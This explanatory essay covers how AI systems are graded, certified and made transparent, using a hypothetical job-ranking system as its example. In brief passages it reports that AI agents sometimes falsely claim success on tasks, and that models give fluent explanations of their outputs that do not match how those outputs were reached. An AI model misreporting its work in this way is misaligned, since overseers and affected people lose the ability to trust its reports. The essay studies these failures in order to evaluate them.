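
Making the metrics indicator a negative anchor would prevent this, because a G for metrics would then mean a G for the criterion. But the specification marks none of these seven indicators as anchors. Even with an anchor, the failure would partly disappear at the next level, where the assessor would average the G with the good grades for suppliers and clean energy and give fairness a C, or a D if she rounded up.

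Privacy has a similar problem. One of its three criteria has a single indicator, whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that broke the law would get a G for that criterion but could still get a C for privacy by earning an A on each of the other two.

Privacy also includes a positive anchor. A developer who can justify claiming that a dataset contains no personal data gets an A for the protection of personal data, regardless of the system's defences against attackers. This is sensible, because attackers cannot extract personal data that isn't there. But the grade then depends on one claim, so an assessor should check it more carefully than an ordinary indicator. The retail chain could not make this claim, because CVs are personal data.

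A more basic limitation is that the seven fairness indicators, like many of ALTAI's questions, cover procedures rather than results. The first version of the ranking software, with its nine-point gap, could have received the same grades as the revised version, because the developer used the same metric and kept the same records for both. A buyer who wants to know how the system treats people also needs the test figures.

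Several 2026 papers look for alternatives to a plain average. Like NIST, *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) holds that strength in one property cannot make up for weakness in another. It takes this idea from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, in which a good life requires several distinct things.

*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for AI agents, uses a weighted average of ten scores but adds a cap. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less out of 100, the total cannot exceed 30. Without the cap, a score with a tenth of the weight could lower the total by at most ten points, however low it was. The cap works much like a negative anchor and has the same weakness at the boundary. An agent that scores 30 for security does not trigger the cap, although it is hardly safer than one that scores 29.9.

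*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts an agent's result on a task as trusted only if it passes four checks: the grader reaches the same verdict again, the answer has a basis in the evidence, the agent has not made a serious false claim about its work, and repeated runs agree. This is much stricter than averaging. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each check and the checks were independent, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. In practice the failures overlap, because an agent that invents an answer often also claims success.

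### Minimum grades and thresholds

The assessor chose the five-point limit on the gap between men and women. With a limit of ten points, the first version would have met the fairness criterion too. The Fraunhofer catalog leaves such numbers open because it has to cover very different applications. Mistakes matter less in software that suggests the next word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. Whoever sets the number has to justify it, but a developer that sets its own limit has an obvious interest in choosing one it can meet. VDE's specification sets no minimum grades either, and leaves companies, users and governments to decide what they require.

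The MISSION KI quality standard, which a German government initiative completed in November 2025, combines the two methods and adds a minimum grade for each criterion. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists VDE, Fraunhofer, PwC Germany, the TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub as contributors. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, an organisation rates its protection needs, as in the Fraunhofer method, and then grades its system from A to D using values, criteria, indicators and observables. The protection need sets the lowest acceptable grade for each criterion, which is A when the need is high.

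Each criterion has its own minimum grade, so a good grade for one cannot make up for a bad grade for another. The minimum depends on how much the criterion matters for the system. In a system that distributes electricity, for example, transparency may matter a great deal and non-discrimination hardly at all. But people decide how high the need is, and a company that rates its need for a criterion as moderate rather than high has to meet a lower minimum grade. Passing means that the documented measures appear appropriate, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk.

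MISSION KI covers only systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold. The Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the retail chain could use the method, but its system would be outside the standard's scope.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalog of TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company. Under its central requirements, the developer must define in statistical terms the domain in which the system will work, set a minimum performance threshold according to the risk, and show that the system meets the threshold on independent samples from that domain.

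The job-ranking system shows why sample size matters. The revised version had a gap of three points in a test with 400 qualified people of each sex. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about four points in women's favour to about ten points in men's, so the test does not establish that the true gap is below five points. If the measured gap stayed at three points, the developer would need about 3,300 qualified applicants of each sex to show that the true gap is below five, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. A large employer might have that many, but a small one would have to pool data with others, accept a weaker conclusion or choose a looser limit.

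Schweighofer and colleagues also list mistakes they found in real audits, including poorly defined domains, neglected biases, missing checks for changes in the data, and data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during training. In the job example, leakage could happen if someone applied twice and the developer put one application in the training data and the other in the test. The list draws on practical experience, but several of the people who compiled it work for TÜV AUSTRIA or its joint venture TRUSTIFAI and are describing their own product. Statistical testing also still requires judgement, because someone has to decide how large a gap the risk allows.

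### Value judgements and trade-offs

Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that their grades involve value judgements. They quote the AI Ethics Impact Group, which devised the four-level model, as writing that "the normative load runs through all four levels". Nobody can deduce from the word "fairness" which criteria belong to it, which questions to ask, or whether having a single metric deserves an E or a C.

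The specification's placement of energy use is a good example. The group's original report, published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), listed environmental sustainability as a separate value, alongside justice. VDE's specification puts it under fairness. This can be defended, since pollution harms people who don't benefit from the software. But it also meant that the developer's clean energy helped raise the job-ranking system's fairness grade from C to B. Under the older arrangement, a buyer would have seen separate grades for the treatment of people and for the environment.

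Trade-offs between dimensions require similar judgements. In the job example, removing information about career breaks reduced the gap between men and women but made the ranking less accurate. Under VDE's specification, the grade depends on whether the developer identified such a trade-off and whom it consulted, not on whether it chose well. The Fraunhofer catalog has the assessor judge the choice itself, but that judgement rests on argument.

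A weighted average fixes how much a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another. If fairness has twice the weight of reliability, one extra point for fairness makes up for two points lost on reliability, whether or not the people affected would agree. Evaluators who choose the weights after seeing the results can also choose which system scores highest. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports eight separate dimensions and allows a weighted total only if the evaluators declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use.

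The main international project in this area also gives separate scores. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024), part of a worldwide engineering organisation, announced a joint specification with VDE, the Positive AI initiative and the French research institute IRT SystemX. It grades six principles instead of giving a single pass or fail, and Jean-Philippe Faure, who led the project, said it addressed "the dependencies between the principles". The partners passed the specification to an IEEE working group, which approved the first draft of a standard, P8000.1, in April 2026. According to IEEE, the draft gives one score for each of the European expert group's seven requirements, including accountability, which was not among the six principles of 2024.

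With separate scores, a buyer can see that a system is strong on privacy and weak on fairness, but she has to decide whether that is acceptable. The IEEE draft also lets assessors select criteria to suit regional norms, laws and cultural values, so an assessor in one country can ask about the forms of discrimination that matter there. The drawback is that a score from Germany and a score from Japan may be based on different questions.

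### When assessors disagree

VDE's fixed questions should reduce disagreement, but many of the answer options differ by only one word. A developer who has identified "all" target groups gets a B and one who has identified "most" gets a C, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about which word applies.

Rounding can also magnify small differences in grading. The job-ranking system had 11 points across the seven indicators for fairness during development. If a second assessor gave it a B instead of a C for analysing its data, the total would be 10 and the average 1.43, which rounds to a B. Averaging that B with the two As for suppliers and the environment would give 0.33, which rounds to an A. A one-grade difference on one indicator would thus raise the overall fairness grade from B to A, for a system with a single fairness metric. Keeping the decimals until the end, or publishing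 them next to the letter, would largely avoid this.

Organisations can measure how far their assessors agree. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel of technical and business staff who scored vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. It recommends reporting standard agreement statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It also warns against scores that are too consistent across unrelated dimensions. A rater who likes a product may mark it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. The panel's organisers could not calculate agreement between raters because they had not kept the individual scores. Organisers of any assessment could avoid this mistake by saving each assessor's scores before the group discusses them.

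Another option is to have a second person review the verdict. In IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, a company submits evidence for each criterion and writes a "Case for Ethics" with feedback from an assessor. A separate certifier then reviews the case before IEEE issues a certificate. The second review is useful because the assessor has been helping the company prepare and may find it hard to be critical. But the certifier sees much the same documents as the assessor, and so may not discover evidence that the company left out.

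MISSION KI makes outside validation optional. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers help with applying the standard. VDE's consultants and the customer analyse the system and document the results together. A small company may learn a lot from this, but readers of the final report should know that the customer helped to write it.

### Applications with several parts

Many applications contain more than one model. The retail chain might use a supplier's language model to extract dates and qualifications from CVs, and its own model to rank the applicants. For each indicator, VDE's specification uses the lowest grade that any part receives. If the chain has fully documented the origin of its own training data but the supplier reveals nothing, the indicator for data origin gets a G. This strict rule stops a company from hiding a poor component behind a good one.

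Suppliers can also earn a partial label by proving the grades for their component. A company that builds the component into a product can then use those grades without rechecking them. This saves a lot of work when hundreds of products contain the same model.

But an application can fail even when each of its components passes. Suppose the language model sometimes misses the dates on foreign CVs, and the ranking model treats a missing date as a period of unemployment. Even if the language model extracts 98% of dates correctly and the ranking model is fair when its data is complete, the application would rank immigrants too low. Neither the lowest grade nor a partial label would reveal this. Someone has to test the whole application with real CVs and compare the results for applicants with foreign and domestic qualifications.

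Agents make the problem harder, because they choose their own sequence of steps and may use other software. A recruiting agent could rank applicants fairly and then email only those whose addresses it found quickly. AgentAudit scores stages such as planning and tool choice separately and keeps a full record of each run, so an investigator can find the step that went wrong. The IEEE draft covers both individual components and complete systems, which at least lets an assessor give the finished product its own scores.

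### What current certificates cover

Certification bodies have also begun to distinguish between more and less thorough examinations. The TÜV organisations, German companies known for car inspections, will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. They tried it out with a software company, a care advice service and the police of Baden-Württemberg.

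*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes the programme's three certificates. AI Core Check covers basic quality and security for systems that are not high-risk. For AI Risk Coverage, inspectors study documents and visit the provider to see how it limits the risks of a particular use. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs. The retail chain's software would be too risky for the Core Check. For Risk Coverage, inspectors might confirm that the developer has a sound procedure for measuring the gap between men and women. AI Assurance could include measuring the gap itself, if fairness were one of the selected properties. Hesse points out that a certificate therefore has to show what the inspectors examined.

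Companies can seek an assessment before 2027. TÜV AUSTRIA's September 2026 press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, advertises independent certification through TRUSTIFAI, and VDE still offers the 2022 version of its specification alongside MISSION KI.

All these verdicts can go out of date. A MISSION KI result applies only to the version the organisation assessed. It lapses if the system's purpose changes, the developer modifies the system significantly, or outside conditions change enough to affect it. For the retail chain, this could happen when it starts using the same software to hire warehouse staff, or when applicants begin to write their CVs with AI and the old signs of a good candidate no longer identify good candidates. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes one way to keep verdicts current, in which developers connect the requirements of a certification scheme to the software they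 already use to track tasks and release new models. A proposed change to the ranking model could then trigger a new fairness test before the changed model scores any applicants.

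## What transparency means and how it is measured

The hypothetical retail chain could call its job-ranking software transparent because the application form mentions AI, because the developer has described the training data, or because an outside auditor can test it. These measures give different information to different people, and a company can take one without the others.

### Five kinds of transparency

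| Kind | Question it answers | Who mainly needs it | In the job-ranking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-use disclosure | Is AI involved? | Users and affected people | A notice on the application form |
| Documentation | What did the developer build, from what data and for what use? | Deployers, auditors and regulators | A description of the past applications in the training data |
| Explanation | Why did the system give this output, or how does it generally behave? | Recruiters and rejected applicants | The reasons for a low score |
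| Traceability | What happened in this case, and when? | Auditors and people investigating complaints | A log of each score and the software version that produced it |
| Inspection | Are the company's claims true, and what has it left out? | Auditors, regulators and researchers | Access to the software, so that outsiders can submit test CVs |

Suppose an accountant who qualified abroad applies for a job and never hears back. She knows from a notice on the form that software was involved. A log could show that the software scored her 41 out of 100 and that no recruiter opened her application. An explanation could give the reason for that score, for instance that the software did not recognise her qualification. An auditor could use the documentation to see whether the training data included many people with foreign qualifications, and so whether other applicants were likely to have the same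 problem. To find out how many did, someone would have to submit test CVs or examine past scores.

Inspection differs from other forms of transparency because the outsider chooses the questions. A company writes its own notices and documentation and decides what to log and explain, so it can leave out anything embarrassing. An inspector can look for things the company never mentioned.

The information people need also depends on their job. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, asks participants to imagine themselves in different roles. As members of a product team choosing a model for a chatbot, they rank the value of knowing the model's confidence in its answers, having information about its training data, and seeing reports that compare it with other models. As policymakers who have asked an AI system about transparency standards, they see options such as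 a label stating that AI wrote the answer and a list of its sources. The label adds nothing for the policymaker, who already knows that AI wrote the answer, but it would matter more to a colleague who later found the text in a briefing.

### How seven documents treat transparency

Official documents differ in the kinds of transparency they require. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents that are influential in Europe. Five were mentioned earlier: the European expert group's guidelines, the EU AI Act, the OECD's classification framework, VDE SPEC 90012 and the Fraunhofer catalog. The other two are ISO 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, and IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns when designing any kind of system.

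The researchers drew 24 criteria from the documents. One is whether a document defines transparency or a closely related term. Three concern the stage of a system's life (development, operation or retirement), eleven the content of the information, and nine the audience. For each criterion, a document got a "yes" if it distinctly adopted the idea, a "no" if it did not refer to it, and an "unclear" if it supported it only implicitly. At least two researchers analysed each document. A group of at least five settled disagreements, and chose "unclear" when they could not fully agree.

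| Topic | Documents that clearly cover it |
|---|---|
| Code, models and training data | All seven |
| Explanations of particular outputs | All except IEEE 7000 |
| Telling users that the system is AI | All except ISO 22989 and IEEE 7000 |
| Users as an audience | All seven |
| Affected people who are not users | All except ISO 22989 |
| Testing and auditing organisations | Four |
| Regulators and public authorities | The AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012 |
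| Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model | The AI Act |
| Retirement of the system | ISO 22989 |

All seven documents treat transparency as dependent on the audience, though many are vague about who the audiences are. They mention users more consistently than they mention auditors and regulators, who are much better placed to check what a company tells them.

Some of the gaps are understandable, since a terminology standard has little need to list everyone who should receive information, and most of the documents are older than the current general-purpose models. But Genovesi and colleagues found no two documents with fully compatible ideas of transparency. They think this is partly because the documents mostly define transparency by the measures they propose, without first stating its goal. The OECD, VDE and Fraunhofer documents have no clear definition. A company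 that says it "meets transparency requirements" therefore tells readers little unless it names the document.

The comparison was a pilot study, and the researchers chose the documents based on discussions about German standardisation. It left out ISO/IEC 12792, a standard for classifying kinds of AI transparency. The ratings also required interpretation. For example, the researchers inferred from a passage about specifying data for machine learning that IEEE 7000 covers the development stage.

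### Three sources of opacity

A company may adopt a clear definition of transparency and still have a system that outsiders cannot understand. Jenna Burrell, of the University of California, Berkeley, examined why in a 2016 article, which DataEthics.eu's *How the machine 'thinks'* introduces to a general audience. She distinguishes opacity that comes from secrecy, from a lack of expertise, and from the nature of machine learning, each of which needs a different remedy.

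When a company keeps its methods secret, a regulator can require disclosure or a customer can demand it in a contract. But publishing everything can be unwise. If the developer revealed exactly which phrases raise an applicant's score, people would paste them into their CVs. Weller (2017) reviews cases where transparency can do harm, particularly when the parties have conflicting interests, as the chain and its applicants do here. An auditor with confidential access could check the software without helping applicants to game it.

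Disclosure does not help people who lack the expertise to use it. They need training or, more realistically, someone to interpret the material for them, such as a journalist or a statistician working for a trade union. *Transparent to whom?* goes further and argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

A large machine learning model contains billions of numbers learned from data, and even an engineer who can see them all cannot tell just by reading them why the model ranked one applicant above another. If a simpler model, such as a points system with ten factors, is accurate enough, the developer could use that instead. Otherwise, researchers can study how the model's outputs change when they alter its inputs. The developer can also document what it wanted the model to do and how it decided that the model worked well enough, without having to understand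 every calculation.

### O'Neill's four conditions

Onora O'Neill's standard for openness concerns the people who receive the information. In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a British Academy briefing, she describes transparency as only "putting content in the public domain". This gives organisations some incentive to behave well, but people with little time or knowledge often cannot use the content. NeurIPS's *Trustworthy Algorithms*, a set of slides by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, lists the four conditions of what she calls "intelligent openness":

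- **Accessible:** the audience can find the information and obtain it.
- **Intelligible:** they can understand it.
- **Usable:** they can do something with it, such as appeal against a decision or repeat a test.
- **Assessable:** they can judge how reliable it is. The Royal Society (2014), which applies similar conditions to scientific data, includes judging the competence of the people who produced it.

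Information can be true and easy to understand without being assessable. Spiegelhalter's slides describe a "fairly useless" hospital computer system that nevertheless had the good effect of reducing the number of patients who had operations. The forms and the computer had encouraged junior doctors to make a diagnosis, so more of them correctly recognised abdominal pain with no specific cause. If a hospital had published only the fall in operations, readers could not have told that little of it was due to the software.

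Meeting the conditions takes work. In *An intelligently open enterprise*, Collins (2012), who helped to write the Royal Society's report on open science, estimates that preparing scientific data properly for scrutiny and reuse costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. Collins adds that releasing information on a large scale does not usually meet the conditions.

Whether a complete technical file makes a system transparent depends on who is reading it. If the developer sent the rejected accountant 600 pages of code, data descriptions and test reports, she would have all the information, but she could not understand it, use it in an appeal or judge whether the tests were any good. The same file could meet all four conditions for an auditor.

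The accountant could understand a one-page summary, but it would be no easier to assess, because she would have to take the developer's word for it. She needs a summary she can act on and someone independent who can check it against the file. Genovesi and colleagues looked for something similar under audience-specific transparency. A document got a "yes" only if it clearly suggested several levels of information about the same system, so a single plain-language document for everybody did not count.

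Fluent explanations that do not match how a model reached its output are harder to deal with. The chain might use a language model to write its rejection letters, and the accountant's letter might cite her lack of experience with payroll software. She can understand this and take a course. But if the language model was given only her CV and the rejection, it produced a plausible reason without any information about how the ranking software scored her.

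A model's explanation of its own answer can also be wrong, because the model generates the explanation as further text, which need not match the process that led to the answer. One of the options in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* is a list of sources with a statement that the system chose them because they are "widely referenced in AI governance". A reader can check whether the sources exist and support the answer, but not whether the system chose them for the stated reason.

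An auditor with access to the ranking software could test the letter by changing one item in the CV at a time. Adding payroll experience might raise the accountant's score from 41 to 42, while removing a two-year career break might raise it to 63. The letter would then have given the wrong reason. The accountant cannot run this test, so the letter is not assessable for her. For the auditor, the letter could meet all four of O'Neill's conditions and still be false, because they make it possible to detect a false explanation but do not require the explanation to be true. O'Neill treats honesty as a separate part of trustworthiness, along with competence and reliability. An assessor should check whether explanations match the system's behaviour as well as whether people understand them.

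### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers have several standard formats for documentation, which save readers from having to search a full technical file.

A *datasheet* explains why and how a dataset was collected and cleaned, what it contains, and which uses it suits. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet for the ranking software would show that the training data came from applications for office jobs, which should make the chain hesitate before using the software to hire warehouse staff.

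A *model card* is a short document that lists a trained model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and test results for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. The gap between qualified men and women would belong in the test results.

A *system card* describes a model together with the safeguards and other software around it. AI companies publish system cards with major releases, often with long accounts of their safety tests. One company's "model card" may contain much the same information as another's "system card". Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns these documents into a set of trading cards, so that readers can compare the safety evidence for different models and find gaps in the reporting.

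Providers normally write these cards themselves, so the claims in them are not independent and need checking. A card can also go out of date when the provider changes the model but keeps the product name. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how they disclose changes made after release. They earned 44.4% of the available points on average, with OpenAI highest and Meta lowest.

The same study covered seven hosts, which are companies that run models for customers. Six met three of the four criteria. The main gaps concerned changes to the original model and quantization, in which a host stores the model's numbers less precisely to reduce costs. Quantization can change a model's answers, so the model a customer uses may behave somewhat differently from the one described in the original model card.

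### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which other companies can build applications. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which has 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good disclosure.

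The 34 *upstream* indicators cover what goes into a model, such as where its data came from, how much computing power it needed and how the company treats the people who produce training data. The 30 *model* indicators cover the model's properties, tests and release, including whether the company publishes a log of changes. The 36 *downstream* indicators cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company enforces its rules. The score is out of 100.

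| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024, companies could publish new information in their reports, and did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the researchers revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

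There is also evidence that companies really did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into answering the researchers' questions. Rewarding that effort is reasonable, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because the company may be hiding something or may have declined to fill in a long questionnaire.

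IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in the index's history, but it does not show that IBM's model is safer or more accurate than its competitors'. The researchers check whether a company has disclosed something rather than measuring it themselves. A company can therefore earn the point for energy use however much energy it uses, and the point for evaluating risks even if the results are worrying.

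A company can score very high and still not disclose something important. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A buyer therefore cannot tell how much this overlap has inflated IBM's accuracy figures, despite IBM's high score. Disclosure of the overlap is one of 100 indicators, which also include whether the company discloses its organisational chart.

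A company can also release its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and remain secretive about everything else. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. With the weights, outsiders can run and test a model themselves, but the weights do not show where the training data came from or what the company knows about how people misuse the model.

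The index scores companies on their flagship models, not on the applications their customers build. If the retail chain built its ranking software on IBM's model, it would benefit from IBM's documentation but would still have to explain how its own software scores applicants.

Other scorecards ask different questions and can give quite different results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. The average score was 64.1% of the maximum. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 90.5%. Two of Meta's smaller Llama models tied for third place with 74%, but Meta scored only 31 out of 100 in the 2025 index, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI ranked first in *Silent Updates* but fifth among the six companies the index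 has scored every year. These results are compatible because a company can describe a small model thoroughly, or announce its updates, while revealing little about how it built its flagship.

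## The argument that trust rests on transparency

Most frameworks treat openness as a ground for trust, but few of them spell out the reasoning. Written out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Outsiders cannot see for themselves whether an AI application is trustworthy.
2. Their trust is warranted only if it responds to evidence of trustworthiness.
3. Disclosure supplies this evidence.
4. The people who receive the evidence can assess it and act on it.
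5. Therefore, transparency produces warranted trust.

By the same reasoning, transparency about a bad system leads to warranted distrust. The argument therefore implies that transparency will make people better at telling which systems to trust, not that it will make AI popular.

### Why outsiders cannot judge quality

The best-known defence of the first premise comes from economics. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. After a few months, an owner knows whether her car is a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

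In the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) gives the example of a used-car market. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner, so every sale would leave both sides better off. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay the average value, which is $1,600 if 40% of the cars are lemons. That is just enough for the owners of good cars to sell. If half the cars are lemons, the average is $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them. Only lemons remain on sale, at $1,000 or less.

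In Akerlof's own model the market disappears completely. Quality varies evenly from zero upwards, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The average car on sale is then worth p/2 to its owner, and to a buyer it is worth

3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4

This is less than p whatever the price, so nobody buys.

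Suppose the retail chain is choosing between two suppliers of job-ranking software. One spends heavily on testing how its software treats women and the other doesn't, but their demonstrations look the same. If the chain will only pay an average price, the careful supplier may not recover the cost of its tests, and may drop them or leave the market. Akerlof counts this as part of the cost of dishonesty, which includes both the money buyers lose and the honest business that dishonest sellers drive out.

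One objection to the premise draws on the institutions that Akerlof says reduce the problem, such as guarantees, licences and brand names. Buyers can abandon a brand after a bad experience, so perhaps they don't need to see inside the product. But this works only if they notice the fault. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that a driver may not know whether a defect wore out her brakes early, and a patient may not know whether the hospital staff caused a bad outcome. Similarly, the retail chain never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. The applicants may suspect a fault, but they are not the supplier's customers, so they cannot switch to another supplier.

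Ratings by other users are only a partial solution. According to O'Neill's *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), consumer rankings help people to place trust only if a representative sample of customers has rated a standardised product. A chatbot that its provider updates every few weeks is hardly standardised. The first premise is therefore strongest for hidden faults, such as discrimination or poor security, and much weaker for a translation tool whose user speaks both languages.

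### Whether checking replaces trust

The second premise is Jacovi and Miller's standard of warranted trust, by which a person's trust should change if the system's quality does. One objection is that evidence makes trust unnecessary. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a selection from her Reith Lectures, writes: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." If recruiters reread every application to check the software's ranking, they save no time, but its mistakes can't hurt them. They are not accepting any vulnerability, so they are not trusting the software.

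But evidence is seldom proof. The chain might check the software on 500 old applications and then let it rank 20,000 new ones. The check gives the chain a reason to expect good rankings, but the chain remains vulnerable to bad ones. O'Neill herself thinks checking and trusting are compatible. She describes people who ask a few questions, begin to trust a little, and revise their trust as they see how the other person performs. In her view, people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, including those from auditors and the police.

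The objection holds for constant monitoring. A hospital that has a radiologist read every scan after the software has read it is trusting the radiologist rather than the software. Where a mistake could kill someone, this may well be better, and it fits Bryson's view that nobody should need to trust an AI system. Some of what frameworks call transparency, such as live logs that let staff step in, supports this kind of monitoring. If it worked, it would reduce accidents but not necessarily increase trust.

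### Why a good provider would disclose

Disclosure can supply evidence only if providers release it, including the parts that embarrass them. Two economic models from 1981 suggest that they would do so even if the law didn't require it.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and he may stay silent but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same logic, they should conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

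Competing sellers have a similar incentive. Suppose five suppliers of ranking software would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test that any buyer could repeat. If they all stay silent, buyers assume each would score the average, 70, so the suppliers with 90 and 80 gain by publishing. The three still silent now average 60, so the one with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 60. Buyers then know that the last silent supplier is the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*. Autor describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, because good products now drag down the price of bad ones. Which of the two happens depends on whether sellers have a credible and affordable way to prove their quality.

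Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them, provided that buyers can detect when he is withholding something. If buyers can take in only some of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A provider that has run 40 equally informative tests, and whose customers will read only eight results, would publish its best eight. A properly sceptical customer would assume that the other 32 are no better than the worst of those eight.

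Several conditions of these models are hard to meet with AI. One is that someone must be able to verify the seller's statement after the sale. Buyers can count apples, but Grossman notes that a doctor's claim to be the best in the world is hard to verify. A company's claim that its AI system is fair is similar. Grossman suggests that sellers offer warranties instead when quality is hard to verify but breakdowns are easy to see. For example, a company selling a fraud detector could offer to pay for the frauds the detector misses. Insuring applicants against unfair rejection would be harder, because they would have to prove that the rejection was unfair.

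Proof can also cost too much. In another of Autor's examples, buyers will pay 50% more for a painting than it is worth to its owner, but only if the owner pays $5,000 for an appraisal. If the painting is worth less than $10,000 to its owner, the extra 50% doesn't cover the fee, so the painting goes unsold even if it is genuine. An expensive audit could shut out a small but careful AI company in the same way. Buyers also can't be sure what a seller's silence means when some sellers don't know their own quality, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A provider with a bad test result can then stay silent and look like one that never ran the test.

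Unravelling often fails in practice, as Dranove and Jin found in their review of research on health care, education and finance. The AI industry's silence about the overlap between training data and tests is another example, since customers apparently did not punish companies enough to end it. The models of 1981, in which a law against lying is enough, don't describe this market well, so there is a case for making some disclosures compulsory.

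### How much a disclosure is worth

A truthful disclosure can still be weak evidence. Suppose that 60% of the systems on a market are trustworthy, and that 95% of those pass a certain check. Let f be the share of untrustworthy systems that pass as well. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a system which has passed is trustworthy:

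P(trustworthy | pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × f)

| Untrustworthy systems that pass (f) | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 67% | 20% |
| 20% | 88% | 9% |

In the top row, good and bad systems pass equally often, so a buyer's confidence stays at 60% whatever the result. In the middle row, a pass raises her confidence by only seven percentage points, but the check is still useful for finding bad systems, since a fail lowers her confidence to 20%. In the bottom row, a pass is strong evidence that the system is good.

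A disclosure is therefore useful only to the extent that it separates good systems from bad ones. The ratio 0.95/f measures how well a pass does this. Before the check, the odds that a system is trustworthy are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A pass on the lenient check (f = 70%) multiplies these odds by about 1.4, while a pass on the strict one (f = 20%) multiplies them by 4.75. It would take passes on about five independent lenient checks to raise confidence as much as a pass on one strict check. The questions about procedures in ALTAI and VDE's specification are probably closer to the lenient check, because a careless company can write a policy almost as easily as a careful one.

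The share of bad systems on the market matters too. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market in which people could hand a decision to one of ten AI systems. Every good system carried a high-accuracy badge, but so did a third of the bad systems, or lemons, which did well in tests and badly on new cases. When three of the ten systems were lemons, a system with a badge had an 87.5% chance of being good. The chance fell to 67% with six lemons and 25% with nine. In the market with six lemons, someone who chose a system at random would expect to lose three coins per decision compared with deciding for herself. If she chose only among systems with badges, she would expect to gain three. With nine lemons, she would expect to do worse even with a badged system than by deciding for herself. The badges helped participants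 choose better systems, but less so when lemons were common.

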